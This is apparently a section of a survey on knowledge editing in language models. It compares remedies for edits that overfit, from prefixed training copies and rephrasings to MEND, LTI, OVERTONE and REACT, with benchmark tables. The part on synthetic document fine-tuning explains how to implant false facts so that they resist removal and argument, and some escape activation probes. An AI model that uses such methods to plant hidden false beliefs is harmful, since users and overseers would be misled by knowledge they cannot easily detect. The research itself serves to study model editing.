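| Edits, prefixed copies and unrelated facts | 98.8 / 93.6 / 72.0 | 99.9 / 97.0 / 35.6 |

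On CounterFact, the prefixed copies raised paraphrase accuracy by 30 points and edit success by only 3, so most of the gain is better generalisation. They hardly changed locality, whereas the unrelated facts raised it by 34 points but barely improved paraphrase accuracy. CounterFact measures locality by comparing the new answer with the old one for neighbouring subjects, as EVOKE's relation questions do, so the unrelated facts reduced the kind of Editing Overfit that the relation triggers.

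These sentences may work by showing the model that different subjects have different answers, whether or not the answers are true. One of the two published examples wrongly places Haines Borough, Alaska, in Nevada.

The benefit is less clear for single edits. On GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos replaced the random facts with the 15 facts most similar to the edit and got 87.3 percent on CounterFact's rephrasings, compared with 87.9 percent for the plain FT of Meng and colleagues. Locality was 69.0 percent, compared with 40.4 for FT, so the added text mainly kept the new answer from spreading to other subjects. However, FT trained only one matrix, so the training text may not be the only difference between the two methods.

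Yang and colleagues later added five random prefixes per edit to LocFT-BF, their single-location method, and trained 3,000 CounterFact edits into each model. Edit success stayed within 0.2 points of its earlier value, and general ability stayed within one point. The table compares the resulting paraphrase accuracy with that of the same method run without prefixes in LlamaFactory.

| Model | No prefixes | Five prefixes | No prefixes, LlamaFactory |
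|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.23 | 50.93 | 71.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.53 | 49.70 | 58.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.77 | 44.90 | 41.80 |

The prefixes helped every model, Qwen most of all. On Llama and Mistral, changing the software helped more than adding the prefixes, but Yang and colleagues didn't combine the two. Their CounterFact test varies only the text before the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether a model trained with the prefixes answers reworded questions more accurately.

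### What the extra text does to the model's writing

Fine-tuning on such text can damage ordinary writing. Gangadhar and Stratos measured how varied the model's word sequences were, and the unedited GPT-J scored 622. Training on the edits alone lowered the score to 564, prefixed copies to 551, and unrelated facts to 352, which indicates very repetitive text. When they gave a tenth of the training loss to ordinary Wikipedia text, the score recovered to 609, while their average of edit success, paraphrase accuracy and locality fell only from 86.5 to 84.8.

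*Better Call SAUL* (2024) also found that such augmentation improved editing scores but made generated text worse. It attributes the harm particularly to the prefixed copies, which contain unnatural sentence fragments. But in Gangadhar and Stratos's results, the prefixes did little harm and the unrelated facts did most of it. Thousands of short, isolated statements are also unusual training data for a language model, which may be why the Wikipedia text helped so much.

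### More trainable weights with the same text

Gangadhar and Stratos trained GPT-2 XL on the same augmented CounterFact edits twice, once with low-rank adapters, which train fewer parameters, and once with full fine-tuning of the model's own weights. Edit success was 98.8 percent both times, but paraphrase accuracy was 86.5 percent with adapters and 91.2 percent with full fine-tuning.

Locality was 74.3 percent with adapters and 74.4 percent without, so the higher score doesn't come from the model giving the new answer to unrelated prompts. Gangadhar and Stratos didn't measure how far the weights moved, so a larger update could account for some of the gain.

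### Rewordings and other facts about the subject

To test real rewordings, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten rephrasings of each edit and ten statements of other facts about the same subject, and discard any that didn't meet the requirements. MEMIT normally searches for its replacement vector using the edit prompt and five copies of it with random text in front. In one version, they replaced these copies with rephrasings. In another, they added five other facts about the subject, such as that Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond.

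The rephrasings helped only on rephrased questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on them makes the model give the new answer whenever the subject and relation appear, regardless of phrasing. That would explain the worse scores on two-step questions, which contain both the subject and the relation, but it explains less well why the model would also answer "Philadelphia" when asked for Hughes's profession.

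A simpler explanation covers both cases. "Philadelphia" is correct for every rephrasing, so the crude rule of answering "Philadelphia" whenever Hughes's name appears fits six wordings as well as one. The more varied the wordings, the harder it is to fit them all with a narrower rule based on phrasing.

The other facts about the subject contradict the crude rule, which may be why training on them reduced overfitting. Zhang and colleagues modelled these statements on the benchmark's subject questions, so some of the improvement on those questions comes from training on similar statements. The improvements on relation, prefix and two-step questions are more convincing. Training on rephrasings and other facts together would presumably give both benefits, but this experiment tested them separately.

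### Thousands of documents about one fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) went much further and trained models on invented documents about each fact. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, such as one where cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them once. For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues separately fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with low-rank adapters on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

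Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would use an implanted fact as it uses its other knowledge. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. After document training, the model applied most of the false facts in such tasks. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact and left the rest unchanged. However, the comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it edits single-sentence facts, so each description first had to be split into such sentences.

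One of their experiments separates the effect of rewording from that of varied content. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. With the fewest instructions, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Training on paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions about the fact, the closest test here of paraphrase accuracy. Varied documents worked far better for tasks that required using the fact indirectly. Rewording a fact many times seems to teach a model to recall it under many wordings, but not to reason from it.

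The beliefs were also fairly hard to remove. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, belief fell only slightly. Four rounds of argument with another model also had little effect on belief in most of the facts. Less plausible beliefs were less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could call it false when asked to find errors in a text. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, but not the most plausible ones about recent events.

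The number of trainable weights mattered less than the amount of training. Rank-1 adapters did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapters after one pass through the documents, but performed strongly after ten. Belief also stayed level or grew stronger as model size increased from one billion to 72 billion weights. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, paraphrase accuracy instead fell as the models grew, although those edits used one wording per fact in training.

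#### When the fact comes up uninvited

Training on so much text about one fact makes the model bring it up when answering other questions. One model was trained on the false claim that the ALS drug Relyvrio had strong trial results and unanimous approval. When asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, it offered Relyvrio as an example. This resembles priming more than Editing Overfit in the strict sense, because the test counted any mention of the drug, true or false.

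Mixing web pages into the training data reduced how often the trained model mentioned the subject, as did starting every document with a fixed tag and excluding that tag from the loss. With the tag, the model learns to produce such documents when it is present, and retains the fact without mentioning it everywhere. Even with both measures, the trained model mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced the mentions, but it weakened the model's belief in the fact.

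Tying the training too closely to a prompt can make the edit less robust. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each paired with a system prompt stating that fact. The model believed the stated fact more than it did with an ordinary prompt, but gave up the belief when a user pushed back over several turns. Ordinary document training, which used 10,000 documents per fact in that study, held up better.

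Edits this deep are expensive because they require many documents. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents cost Slocum and colleagues about 80 dollars per fact with one commercial model and would cost about 16 dollars with a cheaper one. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well.

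### Editors that practise on other edits

Learned editors move the extra text to an earlier stage. KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao and colleagues, is a second network $g$ with its own weights $\phi$. It receives the edit prompt $x$, the old answer $o$ and the new answer $o^*$, and predicts a change to the language model's weights, so that $\theta'=\theta+g_\phi(x,o,o^*)$. De Cao and colleagues train it on many practice edits with the objective

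$$\min_\phi\sum_{\hat x\in P_x}L(\theta';\hat x,o^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta,\theta')\le m.$$

$P_x$ contains the edit prompt and, if available, its rephrasings. $C$ measures how far the edited model's output probabilities on other inputs have drifted from the original model's, and $m$ is the maximum drift allowed. Training starts with a large $m$ and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever more than 90 percent of the practice edits succeed, until $m$ reaches a small target value.

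To edit a matrix $W$, the network starts from the ordinary gradient and computes

$$\Delta W = c\left(A\odot\nabla_W L + B\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. $A$ rescales the gradient, $B$ adds a correction, and $c$, a number between 0 and 1, can leave the matrix almost unchanged. The network builds $A$ and $B$ from two short vectors each, which keeps it from needing an output for every weight. It may change any part of the model, yet most of its changes ended up in a small subset of components. Freedom to change many weights doesn't oblige an editor to use it.

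De Cao and colleagues trained the editor with and without rephrasings. Both versions receive only the edit prompt when making a new edit.

| Task and practice text | Edit success | Paraphrase accuracy | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, edit prompts only | 98.80 | 82.69 | 98.14 |
| Fact-checking, with rephrasings | 98.50 | 95.25 | 98.55 |
| Question answering, edit prompts only | 94.65 | 86.50 / 92.06 | 98.73 |
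| Question answering, with rephrasings | 94.12 | 91.20 / 94.53 | 98.56 |

(The question-answering rows again give back-translated rephrasings first and human ones second.)

On fact-checking, training the editor on rephrasings removed nearly three quarters of the paraphrase errors with almost no side effects. All-layer fine-tuning did as well on paraphrases in the same experiments but disturbed far more unrelated verdicts. On question answering, the gain from training on rephrasings was about half as large for human rephrasings as for back-translated ones. The training rephrasings were also back-translations, so the editor may have learned some patterns specific to them.

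KnowledgeEditor did worse on CounterFact, a harder test. In figures that Gangadhar and Stratos reproduce for GPT-2 XL, it scored 84.3 percent on edit prompts, 75.4 on rephrasings and 30.9 on locality, compared with 78.1 on locality for the unedited model. It preserved answers to unrelated zsRE questions well, but evidently not answers about neighbouring subjects.

#### MEND

MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, trains a network to turn a gradient into a weight change. The training uses practice edits, rewarding the new answer on rephrasings and penalising changes elsewhere. The gradient for one token is a product of two vectors, $g\,a^\top$, so the network reads these vectors and returns altered versions, whose product becomes the weight change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the network therefore needs 8,192 inputs instead of the 16.8 million it would need to read the whole gradient.

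Despite that training, MEND handles rephrasings poorly. On EVOKE, it succeeded on 96.90 percent of edit prompts and 54.17 percent of rephrasings in GPT-J, and on 92.92 and 57.47 percent in GPT-2 XL. Plain FT, which has no such training, scored 44 points higher on the same rephrasings in GPT-J and 28 points higher in GPT-2 XL. MEND's overfit rates were also high, so its low paraphrase accuracy was not offset by precise edits.

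MEND's training data may partly determine how well its edits carry over to paraphrases. Gangadhar and Stratos describe MEND as trained on zsRE, and they report that on GPT-2 XL its edit success exceeds its paraphrase accuracy by 11 points on zsRE and by 34 on CounterFact. The two datasets score answers differently, so this comparison is only weak evidence. When MEND made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at once, edit success barely rose, from 15.2 to 15.7 percent.

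### Imitating a model that has read the fact

Language models usually reason better from a fact in their prompt than from an edited one. Learn the Inference, or LTI, by Zhang and colleagues, uses this as a training target. It puts "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" in front of the edit prompt, runs the unedited model on the result, and trains the edit to make the model behave similarly without that sentence. The total loss is

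$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}}$ compares the two models' internal representations at the subject's last token, in a layer above the edited one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}$ compares their probabilities for every possible next token, which discourages the edited model from becoming more certain of "Steve Jobs" than a model given the sentence in its context. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss that makes the new answer likely.

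Zhang and colleagues added these terms to the vector search in ROME and MEMIT. Edit success was 100 percent in every case. The table shows paraphrase accuracy and two overfit rates before and after the change.

| Model and method | Rephrasings | Same subject | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.27 → 92.10 | 78.17 → 69.21 | 53.89 → 34.06 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 92.73 → 90.16 | 74.02 → 61.79 | 42.94 → 27.98 |
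| GPT-J, ROME | 99.27 → 96.27 | 93.23 → 71.62 | 65.09 → 30.17 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95.23 → 91.03 | 82.31 → 70.09 | 49.51 → 38.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 93.60 → 89.42 | 54.37 → 42.58 | 36.01 → 29.68 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 96.80 → 91.71 | 76.64 → 52.40 | 51.82 → 32.48 |

LTI lowered every overfit rate but reduced paraphrase accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues consider that loss acceptable, and it probably is for ROME and MEMIT, which rarely memorise wording on this benchmark. Serious errors remain, however. On questions about the same subject, the unedited models prefer the new answer in 3 to 20 percent of cases, while the lowest rate with LTI is 43 percent.

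LTI also does more to suppress wrong answers than to produce right ones. The average probability of the correct answer fell slightly on the two-step questions in all six cases and rose on the subject questions in all six, though usually by only one or two points.

The term for output probabilities accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, ROME with LTI performed much like plain ROME. Without the subject term, it still improved on plain ROME, but by less. The full method also outperformed ROME trained on additional facts, and it requires no new text. However, it requires a model whose answers follow the facts stated in its prompt. If the unedited model still answered "Bill Gates" after being given the sentence about Steve Jobs, LTI would train the edit towards the wrong target.

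### Answer tokens that the model already expects

In *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B through adapters for many steps per edit. During training, they measured the loss on the correct answers to rephrased questions and to questions that require reasoning from the new fact. The loss on rephrased questions kept falling, while the loss on reasoning questions fell at first and then rose well above its value before the edit.

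So the edit did overfit, but not to the wording of the training sentence. If longer training had made the model memorise that sentence, the loss on rephrasings should have started to rise too. Early stopping would have protected reasoning in this experiment but reduced accuracy on rephrased inputs.

Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to differences between the tokens of an answer. After "Microsoft was founded by", the model gives "Steve" a very low probability, but once "Steve" is in place, "Jobs" is already likely. The usual loss pushes both probabilities towards 1, so "Jobs" becomes far more probable than any word the model would generate itself, while the probability of "Steve" is still rising. They call this heterogeneous token overfitting.

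Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token its own target. Let $\pi_i$ be the model's current probabilities at position $i$ of the answer, and $\tilde\pi_i$ the same probabilities after removing very unlikely tokens. Let $\delta_i$ put all the probability on the wanted token. The target is

$$\pi_i^{\text{target}}=\mu\,\delta_i+(1-\mu)\,\tilde\pi_i$$

if the wanted token is the most probable one in this mixture, and $\delta_i$ otherwise. Training on a token stops once the divergence between the target and $\pi_i$ falls below a small threshold.

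Suppose $\mu$ is 0.1 and the model gives "Bill" a probability of 90 percent and "Steve" 1 percent. The mixture would give "Steve" about 11 percent, less than "Bill" gets, so OVERTONE uses the usual target of 100 percent for "Steve" instead. If the model gives "Jobs" 90 percent after "Steve", the target for "Jobs" is only 91 percent, and that token soon stops contributing to the update.

OVERTONE's loss adds negligible computation, needs no new text, and works with adapters, caps or any choice of layer. However, it doesn't cover other questions. Its target keeps the model from becoming needlessly certain about easy tokens, but the hard token, which accounts for most of the edit, is still trained on a single sentence. This is consistent with OVERTONE's low locality on CounterFact in *KLOD*.

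### Switching the edit on only where it applies

REACT, by Zhong and colleagues, changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. It uses the model's activations on 512 pairs of short prompts, which differ only in their subject, to compute one direction for each layer that represents the change from the old belief to the new one. When a user asks a question, a small classifier predicts from the activations whether the edit is relevant. If so, REACT shifts the activations along these directions by a learned amount; otherwise, the original model answers unchanged.

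The training loss combines the probability of the new answer with a penalty for changing the output on unrelated prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhong and colleagues report less overfitting on nearly all EVOKE measures and a reasonable balance of edit success, paraphrase accuracy and locality on CounterFact.

Both failures depend largely on the classifier. If it fails to recognise a rephrased question, the model gives the old answer, however good the learned direction is. The classifier may also accept a question about Luka Doncic's teammates because it names Doncic, and the same shift then makes "Lakers" more likely. The weights can't accumulate damage, but the system must keep the classifier and the directions available for as long as the edit should last.

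### Which failure each remedy treats

| Remedy | Wording memorisation | New answer where it doesn't belong | Extra data | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text before the prompt | less, on CounterFact | about the same | 5 to 15 prefixes per edit | more training sentences |
| Rephrasings, in MEMIT | less | more | 10 generated rephrasings per edit | small |
| Unrelated or similar facts | little change | less for neighbouring subjects | 15 to 20 facts per edit | more training sentences |
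| Other facts about the subject, in MEMIT | not the target | less on all four overfit tasks | 10 generated facts per edit | small |
| Synthetic documents | direct questions answered well | fact mentioned uninvited, less so with web text and a tag | up to 40,000 documents per fact | long fine-tuning run per fact |
| KnowledgeEditor with rephrasings | less | rare on its own tests, common on CounterFact | practice edits and rephrasings | one training run per model |
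| MEND | still common | common | practice edits and rephrasings | one training run per model |
| Learn the Inference | slightly more | less, but still common | none | extra runs of the unedited model |
| OVERTONE | good scores on rephrasings | low locality on CounterFact | none | negligible |
| REACT | depends on the classifier | less | 512 prompt pairs | classifier runs with every question |

Gangadhar and Stratos trained 10,000 edits in about two and a half hours on eight GPUs, or about seven seconds of GPU time per edit. Writing synthetic documents for the same number of edits, at $16 to $80 per fact, would cost $160,000 to $800,000 before any training. That may be worth paying for a handful of facts that the model has to reason from. For a long list of routine corrections, training on a few rephrasings and a few contrasting facts per edit is more realistic, though the training data also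 needs ordinary text to protect the model's writing.
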